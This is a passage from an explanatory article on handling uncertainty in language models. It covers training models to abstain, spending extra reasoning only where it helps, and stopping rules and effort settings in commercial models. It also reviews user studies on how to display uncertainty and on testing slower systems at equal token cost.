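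Training rewards offer a simple explanation. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.4, abstaining is better whenever the chance of being right is below 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also gave fewer right ones. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

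Teaching a model to abstain doesn't seem to make it worse at hard problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained two models on questions with missing premises, then gave them eight attempts at each of 450 difficult math problems. The share solved at least once rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model. These gains amount to two and five problems, so performance was essentially unchanged. Unproductive hesitation also made up a smaller share of both models' reasoning.

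A related problem affects agents. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which models had no suitable tool for a request and should have declined it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the models more likely to invent a tool call, even when they trained only on GSM8K math problems. Prompt instructions helped only slightly. They worked better in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, where a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention with little needless refusal. A prompt is therefore worth trying first, because it requires no training and a builder can add it to a commercial model.

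## Giving extra reasoning only where it helps

Longer reasoning corrects some answers, makes others wrong and leaves most unchanged, so applying it to every question wastes much of the computation. A more efficient system answers quickly, estimates how unsure it is, and reasons for longer only when that is likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. It needs a trigger for selecting which questions get extra reasoning and a stopping rule for ending that reasoning.

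### From a quick attempt to a final answer

The procedure has six steps:

1. The model answers the question briefly.
2. The system estimates how unsure the model is about that answer, for example from its stated confidence or from agreement among several quick answers.
3. The trigger decides whether the quick answer is good enough. If it is, the user gets it.
4. If it isn't, the model reasons at greater length or draws more answers.
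5. The stopping rule ends this work when more of it is unlikely to help, or when the budget runs out.
6. The system estimates the uncertainty again, and then answers, asks the user a question, looks something up or declines.

The system should skip the fourth step for some questions. If someone asks for a dog's dose without giving the dog's weight, the system should ask for the weight. If the model lacks an isolated fact, the system should search for it.

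Whether a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. This threshold only makes sense if the model's confidence is calibrated.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has to answer 1,000 questions. Quick answers take 300 tokens each, and 800 of them are right. The trigger flags 250 questions, which include 140 of the 200 errors. The model then reasons about each flagged question for 3,000 tokens, which corrects 70 wrong answers and makes 8 right ones wrong. If it reasoned at that length about all 1,000 questions, it would correct 90 wrong answers and make 30 right ones wrong.

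| Approach | Right answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers only | 80.0% | 0.30 million |
| Quick answers, then long reasoning on 250 random questions | about 81.5% | 1.05 million |
| Quick answers, then long reasoning on the 250 flagged questions | 86.2% | 1.05 million |
| Long reasoning on every question | 86.0% | 3.00 million |

The trigger does as well as using long reasoning on every question because long reasoning would barely change the score on the other 750, fixing 20 answers and breaking 22. That difference of two answers in 1,000 would be too small to be meaningful in a real test, but the trigger would still save almost two million tokens. The tie in accuracy also depends on those 22 broken answers. If long reasoning broke none of them, using it on every question would get 88.2% right.

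The table leaves out the tokens used to estimate uncertainty. Asking the model for its confidence adds only a few tokens, but drawing four more quick answers to every question would add 1.2 million, more than doubling the total to 2.25 million.

The result also depends on a very good trigger. This one catches 70% of the errors and flags 14% of the right answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. A trigger that flagged 250 questions would catch about 115 errors at an AUROC of 0.79 and about 80 at 0.65. If long reasoning fixed and broke answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would be about 84.7% at 0.79 and 82.8% at 0.65, both lower than using long reasoning on every question.

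The model answers only 172 of the 250 flagged questions (69%) correctly even after long reasoning, compared with 690 of the other 750 (92%). Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a reliable answer, so the system needs the second estimate of uncertainty.

### Why doubt alone is the wrong trigger

The benefit of extra reasoning depends on more than the chance that the quick answer is wrong. If that chance is $q$, extra reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$, and it spoils a right answer with probability $b$, the expected gain is

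$$G = qf - (1-q)\,b$$

For the flagged questions in the example, $q$ is 0.56, $f$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.073, so the gain is 0.25, or about 25 more right answers per 100 questions. For the unflagged questions, the gain is slightly below zero.

An uncertainty estimate measures only $q$, the chance that the model's first answer is wrong. A model asked for a stranger's birthday is almost certainly wrong, but $f$, the chance that reasoning corrects a wrong answer, is close to zero, so reasoning gains almost nothing. For a long multiplication, $q$ might be 0.3, $f$ 0.8 and $b$, the chance that reasoning spoils a correct answer, 0.02, which gives a gain of 0.23. A trigger based only on uncertainty would rank the birthday question above the multiplication.

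Such a trigger also misses errors the model makes with confidence. In the invented example, 60 errors went unflagged, and long reasoning could have fixed 20 of them. A builder can address this by setting some rules by type of question, such as always reasoning at length about arithmetic and always searching for recent events. The builder can estimate $f$ and $b$ by running both the quick and the long version on a few hundred questions with known answers and comparing the results for each type of question and level of doubt.

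Zhai and colleagues turn expected gain into a rule for dividing a fixed budget. They put a price $\lambda$ on each sampled answer and choose the number of samples $n$ that maximizes

$$\text{accuracy}(n) - \lambda n$$

Suppose we subtract one percentage point per sample to get the net value. The table shows the results for three invented questions, with the best net value in bold.

| Question | Accuracy with 1, 4 and 16 samples | Accuracy minus price |
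|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98%, 99%, 99% | **97**, 95, 83 |
| Responsive | 40%, 55%, 62% | 39, **51**, 46 |
| Intractable | 5%, 5%, 4% | **4**, 1, −12 |

The easy question and the intractable one get one sample each, because the first doesn't need more and the second wouldn't benefit from them. Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern in competition mathematics, where the best allocation gave most of the extra samples to problems of medium difficulty. Raising the penalty per sample never increases the total number of samples, so a program can search for the penalty that matches the budget.

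These accuracies aren't known in advance in a live system, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from 16 features, such as the length of the question, the presence of fractions and an entropy estimate from one quick call. With DeepSeek-V3 and a budget averaging three samples per question, this got 57.5% of the problems right. Assigning the samples at random got 53.4%, and perfect knowledge of the accuracies would have given 58.6%. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the classifier matched the ideal choice at least 91% of the time in the main experiments but only 82% in a separate comparison over ten random splits of the data.

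### Estimates made before answering

A system could skip even the quick attempt if it could tell from the question alone that the model would fail. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, and read the probability of "Yes" without generating any text. Their full method, Internal Confidence, also calculates this probability at earlier layers and tokens and takes a weighted average.

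With Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.647 on TriviaQA and 0.607 on SciQ, a set of science questions. The probability at the last layer and token alone did just as well (0.649 and 0.613), but its AUROC was only 0.533, close to chance, on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. This makes sense if a model can often recognize a familiar subject but can't foresee a mistake in a calculation it hasn't started.

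Chen and colleagues used the score to decide when to look up information and when to pass a question to a larger model. Both uses reduced costs without lowering overall performance. They suggest also using the score to trigger slow reasoning. Judging by Phi-3's results, however, it would be a weak trigger for mathematics, where longer reasoning tends to help most.

### Sampling until the vote settles

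When the extra work consists of drawing more answers, the simplest stopping rule is to stop once the vote is unlikely to change. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, looks only at the two most common answers. Suppose $a$ samples support the leading answer and $r$ support the runner-up. If every split between the two was equally likely at the start, the probability that the leader really is the more common answer is

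$$P = \frac{1}{2^{m}}\sum_{k=0}^{a}\binom{m}{k}, \qquad m = a + r + 1$$

Three matching samples give an estimated 93.8% probability that their answer is the one the model gives most often, and four give 96.9%, so with a threshold of 95% the system stops after four unanimous answers. If one of the first five differs, the probability is 89.1%, and the system keeps sampling until the split is at least 6 to 1. Because the formula only estimates which answer is most frequent, the system accepts a wrong answer that the model gives consistently as easily as a right one.

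Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, argue that a stopping rule should instead predict whether more samples would improve the answer. They drew up to 128 responses per question from a version of Qwen2.5-7B and checked the combined answer after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. On GPQA, they examined 792 steps between consecutive checkpoints, up to 64 responses. The answer went from wrong to right in 42 steps and from right to wrong in 14. In six of those 14, the leading answer's share of the vote grew even though the answer got worse.

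AERA is a small neural network that decides at each checkpoint whether to continue. It uses 55 measurements, including agreement between responses, recent changes in that agreement, similarity in meaning and the computation already spent. It was trained to continue when the current answer was wrong and a later one would be right. In use, its input comes only from the responses so far.

Wang and colleagues chose AERA's threshold on 50 GSM8K questions and tested it on 300 others. AERA answered 92.61% correctly, compared with 93.01% when drawing 128 responses to every question, and used 96% fewer tokens. But drawing four responses to every question gave 92.47% accuracy, and AERA stopped at four on 283 of the 300 questions. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from not drawing 128 responses to easy problems, which a fixed limit would achieve without a controller.

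GPQA is a better test because its questions are harder. In a replay of stored responses, AERA got 38.4% right with an average of 34 responses per question. Shuffling its decisions among the questions lowered this to 33.9%, so AERA had some ability to tell which questions needed more responses. But using 32 responses for every question got 37.8% right, less than one percentage point below AERA. Adaptive-Consistency got 39.0% right but needed an average of 82 responses. When Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate questions, Adaptive-Consistency matched AERA on GSM8K and did better on GPQA.

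On the 16 GPQA questions where a right answer later turned wrong, AERA had an accuracy of 69%, compared with 37% for Adaptive-Consistency. AERA stopped after 17 responses on average, compared with 110 for Adaptive-Consistency. The researchers identified these questions in hindsight, and any rule that stops early has an advantage on questions chosen because later answers got worse. For most builders, a fixed limit or a rule based on agreement is a better starting point than a trained controller.

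If the samples still disagree, changing the prompt may help more than repeating it. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) adds the model's responses to similar questions to the prompt as examples. On GPQA, eight attempts with such examples included at least one right answer for 87.9% of questions, compared with 85.9% for eight with the original prompt. The full method uses the true answers to decide which questions the model has solved, so it couldn't be used unchanged in a live system.

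### Models that choose their own reasoning mode

Developers can also train a model to choose how much to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to begin each response with one of three words: "NoThink" for a quick answer, "Short" for brief reasoning, or "Long" for extended reasoning.

During training, a right answer in Long mode always gets a reward of 1. In the other modes the reward starts higher, at 1.3 for NoThink and 1.2 for Short, but falls with every token. NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. The model therefore gets the most reward by choosing the briefest mode in which it can solve the problem.

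Models trained this way tend to settle on a single mode, because they use a mode with a slight advantage more often in training, which improves it further. Kassenaar and colleagues counter this with a correction that favours neglected modes. They also count a NoThink answer as wrong if it runs past 1,024 tokens and a Short one if it runs past 3,000, which stops the model from choosing a brief mode and then reasoning at length.

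On MATH-500, the trained model got 78.2% right with an average of 2,811 tokens, 41% fewer than the original model, which got 79.6% right with 4,796. Training with any of these rewards might have shortened the answers, so Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions with only one mode each. The trade-off between accuracy and tokens among those versions suggests that a fixed mode would need 27% more tokens to match the trained model's accuracy. By that estimate, the ability to choose a mode accounts for roughly 760 of the 1,985 tokens saved.

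The model mostly used NoThink on the easiest of five difficulty levels and Long on the hardest. It also adapted to tests it hadn't trained on, using 76% fewer tokens than the original model on GSM8K but only 12% fewer on the much harder AIME problems.

An earlier attempt to train a model to choose when to reason longer failed on the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and longer reasoning solved almost none of the problems it had failed. Within 30 to 50 training steps, the model was using the same mode every time. The failed problems were hard, but the expected gain from longer reasoning was close to zero, so the model had nothing to learn about when to use it.

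### Ending a chain of thought early

A stopping rule can also end a single chain of reasoning before the model would end it. Some methods pause the reasoning at intervals, ask for a trial answer, and stop once confidence in that answer is high or the answer stops changing. The pauses slow the system down, and Caldarella and colleagues found that a stable answer can still be wrong.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RPDI-EE, a method that checks the reasoning itself for signs of trouble. It divides the average token entropy in a window of recent text by the average over the whole chain so far. If the chain has averaged 0.12 and the recent window averages 0.30, the ratio is 2.5. When the ratio exceeds a set limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model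 writes its answer.

The idea is that a struggling model keeps changing direction, which produces many forking tokens such as "wait" and "but". These tokens account for most of the entropy, so the average rises mostly because there are more of them. Comparing the chain with itself also avoids setting a single entropy limit for every model and kind of problem.

This rule stops the model when token-level uncertainty rises. That is consistent with the advice to reason for longer when unsure, because the two apply to different kinds of doubt. A trigger measures doubt about the answer before the extra reasoning begins, while RPDI-EE is meant to detect when that reasoning has stopped making progress.

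Guan and colleagues report that their method improves on ordinary reasoning more than other early-exit methods do. But a burst of uncertainty can also mean that the model has found a real mistake and is about to correct it. Users of such a rule should count the corrections it prevents as well as the right answers it preserves.

### Choosing among several chains

Average token probability is a poor predictor of whether an answer is right, but token-level scores can help compare several reasoning chains that answer the same question. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), by Yichao Fu and colleagues, introduces DeepConf, which discards low-confidence chains before a vote and weights the remaining votes by confidence.

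Suppose that ten chains give the answers 14 (five times), 12 (four times) and 15 (once), and that 12 is right. An ordinary vote picks 14. If the three lowest-scoring chains include two of the 14s and the 15, removing them leaves 12 ahead by four votes to three. The score only has to be lower for wrong chains somewhat more often than for right ones, and doesn't have to measure how likely any chain is to be right.

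The method can also save tokens by finishing a few chains to set a confidence threshold, then stopping any later chain whose confidence falls below it. On the 2025 AIME, Fu and colleagues report accuracy of up to 99.9% and up to 84.7% fewer tokens than voting among complete chains.

Mallappa found that this score mostly reflects chain length, at least in one small model. Filtering by the score may therefore improve the vote mainly by removing long chains that ran into trouble. A builder should first test whether discarding the longest chains works as well.

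A separate model can also judge the content of each step. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, scored each step with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check mathematics. Their system used the scores to drop weak continuations and choose the best of ten complete attempts. It also chose its own tools and search method for each problem. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% to 65.4%, though the lower figure comes from a single attempt with far less computation.

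The gains were smaller on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where the checker was less reliable. On the 2024 AIME, the same model's score rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, or from one problem out of 30 to three.

### Effort settings in Claude, GPT and Gemini

The main commercial models already adjust their reasoning to each request, within the effort level that a developer sets. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so Claude can still reason about a difficult problem at low effort, but less than at a higher level. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar setting, the thinking level. Google introduced it with Gemini 3, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) described it as a control on the maximum depth of reasoning. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, in which the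 model does more work on each answer and OpenAI charges for the extra tokens.

| Models | What the developer sets | What the model decides | Stated basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Effort, with five levels on Fable 5.2 (default: high) | When to reason and how much | Complexity, and whether reasoning would improve the answer |
| GPT | Effort, and standard or pro mode | How many reasoning tokens to use | Whether the task is simple or complex |
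| Gemini | Thinking level, with three levels on Gemini 4 Argon (default: medium) | How much to reason | Complexity of the request |

None of these documents says that the model reasons for longer because it is unsure of its answer. OpenAI and Google refer only to the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, written for Claude models from mid-2026, comes closest to describing expected gain, since it says that Claude considers whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. It doesn't explain how the model judges this or how often the judgment is right. The models may have learned in training to respond to their own uncertainty, but a builder can't assume so from the documentation.

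All three companies also let developers cap the total number of output tokens. The cap is a poor way to stop the reasoning because it cuts the model off instead of telling it to finish, so a developer may pay for thousands of reasoning tokens and receive no answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its reasoning models, and Google advises lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small cap.

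A builder can make the effort level depend on uncertainty by first sending each question at low effort with a request for a confidence estimate, then resending those with low-confidence answers at a higher level. For Claude Fable 5.2, the higher level should usually be "high", because Anthropic says that this level gives most of the gain and that further gains are uneven. Anthropic recommends the top level, "max", only for measuring the model's limits and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter.

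Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level in its coding tool affects how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, as well as how long it reasons. At lower effort, Claude tends to ask the user for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. In long agent tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, is more likely to skip a search or a check. A quick attempt may therefore leave out the step that would have revealed a mistake, so the builder should measure the trigger's accuracy at the same effort level as the quick attempts.

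## Showing uncertainty to the reader

Some answers will still be doubtful after the extra reasoning. The system can show this to the reader by colouring the doubtful words, scoring each claim, giving one score for the whole answer, or expressing the doubt in the wording. A display is useful if it helps readers catch more of the model's mistakes without leading them to reject more of its right answers.

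### Three displays of the same medical answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people who did not work in medicine to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The researchers generated the AI's answers in advance so everyone read the same text. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

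A quarter of the participants saw the plain answers. Another quarter saw a red bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Others saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a stated uncertainty for each. The rest saw each word coloured red, with a darker shade when the model had given its tokens a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed overall | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
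|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display raised readers' accuracy. Colouring the words made readers agree with the AI about 6 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same change would have raised accuracy by almost 5 points, but only because readers agreed more often with everything, and they would have missed more of the errors.

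The scores for each step instead led people to check less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information. The drop in searches may have done little harm, because people seem to have given up mostly searches they didn't need. With this display, they searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right.

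The three displays differed in format (a heat map, a diagram and a bar) and in the source of their scores, as well as in their level of detail. The word colours came from token probabilities, and the other scores came from the model's own statements. People may have clicked fewer links because the diagram laid out the arguments, regardless of the percentages it showed. The rise in agreement was significant at the 5% level, but the study compared three displays on about a dozen outcomes, so the rise could be due to chance.

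### What the colours leave out

A word's colour depends on how many other words could have taken its place, and that is often a matter of phrasing, for the same reasons that token probabilities don't measure confidence in the answer. Suppose someone asks about the Sydney Opera House, and the model replies: "Designed by the Danish architect Jørn Utzon, the Sydney Opera House opened in 1975." It actually opened in 1973. With invented probabilities, the display might look like this:

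| Word | Probability | Uncertainty shown | What the model might have written instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | 20% | 80% | "The", to begin with the building |
| Danish | 45% | 55% | "architect", leaving out the nationality |
| Utzon | 99% | 1% | Almost nothing |
| opened | 50% | 50% | "was completed" |
| 1975 | 93% | 7% | "1973" |

The software colors three correct words red and leaves the wrong year almost white. A reader who looks up the red words will find no errors and may conclude that the software has already checked the rest.

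Villavicencio and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that word-level colours give "local reassurance", but they didn't test whether readers took plain words as verified. Some participants used the colours to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

Averaging can also hide uncertainty within a single word, as it does over a whole solution. The software averaged the log probabilities of each word's tokens. If two drug names are about equally likely, and the one the model picks has three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 99% and 99%, the display will show only 21% uncertainty for that name.

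How much a reader can trust the unmarked text depends on how accurately the display marks errors. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong and the display marks 20 claims. If it marks 8 of the wrong ones, only 2 of the 80 unmarked claims are wrong, or 2.5%. If the marks are unrelated to errors, it will mark about 2 of the wrong ones, leaving about 8 of the 80 unmarked claims wrong. That 10% error rate is the same as with no display, but the unmarked claims now look as if they have been checked.

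### Highlights that find errors

Code makes it easier to see what a highlight should mark, because a programmer can test which parts need changing. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that people were likely to edit. The researchers had identified those likely edits by asking other programmers to repair the same code and marking whatever at least four out of six changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters in total.

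In one solution, the highlights on improbable tokens marked a correct "def" but missed a wrong function name and the word "end", which isn't part of Python. In another, they marked correct words such as "if" and "return", while the edit highlights marked only a stray zero. Deleting that zero made the solution pass every test the programmers could run.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
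|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that the programmer changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens was no more helpful than showing plain code. Highlighting likely edits saved about a minute compared with the token highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit highlights also had an unusual advantage because people had already repaired this exact code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired, so its highlights would be less accurate.

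Token probabilities can still be useful if the display applies them only to facts. In the second experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used GPT-3 to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Only the measurements were coloured. One version showed a number in red if its probability was 50% or less and in green otherwise, and another used only the red. On a question where the model tended to give a wrong measurement, 26% of people chose the right car without colours, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone.

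The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Of the 31 people with colours who began this task by asking for a direct comparison, 15 followed up with a useful query, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous, easier task. Without colours, 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up.

However, the researchers made the warning accurate and the second query helpful by giving the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult task. As a result, its errors usually came with low probabilities, and a follow-up usually brought the right figure. The experiment shows that people will act on an accurate warning, but not that an ordinary model's probabilities provide one. Outside the experiment, a model may also repeat its mistake when asked again.

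### "I'm not sure, but"

A model can also express uncertainty in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group had no AI. One of the three groups saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could search the web.

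| Share of participants' answers that were right | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised overall accuracy by about 9 points. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame the question or the sources for the uncertainty, and less likely to blame the system. On questions the AI got wrong, even people who saw first-person hedges were right much less often than people who had no AI.

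Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The improvement therefore can't have come from telling readers which answers to doubt. The hedges seem to have worked partly as a general reminder, because this group also caught more errors in answers without a hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw none).

A system that measures its confidence can do better by hedging only when its answer is likely enough to be wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of right answers by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.7 points when the AI was right. By those figures, a hedge helps more than it hurts only if the AI's answer has more than about a 30% chance of being wrong. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 43%. Based on these rough numbers from an exploratory analysis,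 putting "I'm not sure" on every answer from an accurate model would do more harm than good. Frequent hedging also made people less willing to use the system, with average ratings falling from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

Developers can't rely on a model to hedge in the right places on its own. According to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), language models hedge little and choose their hedging words inconsistently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match the model's internal confidence. It is safer to measure confidence separately and have the software choose a phrase to match.

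### Longer explanations

An explanation can undo the effect of a warning just by being long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each was right. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.6). The models' own probabilities did better on the same questions (AUROC about 0.75 to 0.78).

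In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version typically had 115 words and the short one 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling whether it was right. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version.

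If a system reasons for longer when it is unsure and also shows more of that reasoning, its most doubtful answers will come with the longest explanations. Readers will then have more confidence in those answers, just as a pause can make an answer seem more thoughtful. The length of the visible explanation should depend on what the reader needs to check the answer, not on how long the model worked.

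Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording that matched the models' confidence. They showed people low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of the answers, and afterwards kept only the judgments where the wording matched the models' own probabilities. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But it didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right 39% of the time. They had only their own knowledge and the AI's explanation to go on, and knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who can't find a better one. In the experiments where warnings improved decisions, people could search the web or ask the model again.

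### Trust, and what readers think a score means

Showing uncertainty can raise readers' trust in the system as well as in individual answers. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed 208 IBM employees AI answers that contained errors, first plain and then with six kinds of factuality marking. In the first of two experiments, where about half of the answer was inaccurate, average trust in the system rose from 2.6 out of 7 for the plain answer to between 3.2 and 3.6 with the markings, though the text was the same.

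That increase in trust is reasonable because the markings were accurate. The researchers based the scores on a comparison with a text known to be correct, so the red phrases were wrong. People might trust a system with less reliable scores just as much, without good reason. The study recorded only people's opinions, not their decisions, so it can't show whether the markings would have helped them catch more errors.

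Participants preferred colours on whole phrases to colours on single words. In the second experiment, where the answers had more words to mark, printing a score next to each marked word made the answer harder to check than no marking (rated 3.6 compared with 4.8).

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found only small effects. Its 5,151 participants saw AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with confidence labels, percentages, hedged wording, sources or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display, and this scepticism may also limit how much any display can help in the other medical experiments.

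Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak effects. All eight users wanted to know how confident the AI was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

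### Choosing what to display

A display should show confidence in the claim or answer, and should use token probabilities only where a builder has shown that they are useful for finding errors. If a confidence score ranks answers well but isn't calibrated, a label such as "check this" is less misleading than a percentage.

A single score is enough for a short answer with one main claim. A long answer needs a mark on each doubtful claim, because a reader can't tell from an overall score of 70% which parts of a 500-word text are doubtful. The marks should be few and should cover whole claims. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the doubtful parts of a long answer into a ranked list, with an explanation and a suggested next step for each. In a test with 18 people, this made checking more efficient and less tiring than plain confidence marks did. The test was small, but the suggested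 next steps help readers decide what to do about the doubt, which coloured marks don't.

A good warning identifies the doubtful claim, explains the doubt and tells the reader how to settle it. If five attempts at the Opera House question gave 1973 three times and 1975 twice, the system could write: "I'm not sure about the year. My attempts gave both 1973 and 1975, so please check the Opera House's website." If all five attempts gave 1975, this method would produce no warning even if that year was wrong, so the display shouldn't mark claims without warnings as safe. It should show a green label or the word "verified" only if the system has compared the claim with a source, and the reader should be able to open that source.

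Sometimes it is better to show no confidence score. A score that is high for almost every answer may lead readers to trust wrong answers. A builder who hasn't tested the scores should leave them out and provide sources instead.

The system may also do better to withhold a doubtful answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, and the AI nearly always got them wrong. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while people's confidence more than doubled. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them somewhat more careful, but they still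 said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't attach warnings to the answers, so a clear hedge might have prevented some of this. But in Kim and colleagues' study, participants who used the AI also did worse than people without it when its answer was wrong, even if the answer was hedged. Once a reader has seen a specific answer, a warning doesn't fully cancel its influence. When the chance of being right is too low for the stakes, the system should answer "I don't know" and suggest where to look, without adding its best guess.

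## Testing whether the slower system is better

A slower system can score higher because it used more tokens, because of chance, or because its builder tuned it on the test questions. People may also prefer it without making better decisions with its help. A convincing test has to rule out these explanations, starting with the extra tokens.

### Equal token cost

Suppose a system answers a question, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. If this works better than giving a single answer, the criticism may have helped, but any other use of the extra tokens might have helped too. The simplest alternative to compare it with is a vote among several short answers that use the same number of tokens in total. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) made this kind of comparison and found voting hard to outperform, but it gave no margins of error.

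*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with margins of error, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. On MATH-500, the largest model got 66.7% right with a single answer, which took 543 tokens per question. Self-checking, in which the model wrote eight solutions and picked the best, got 71.3% but used 4,335 tokens. Voting with the same number of tokens got 73.7%. Across 36 such comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse.

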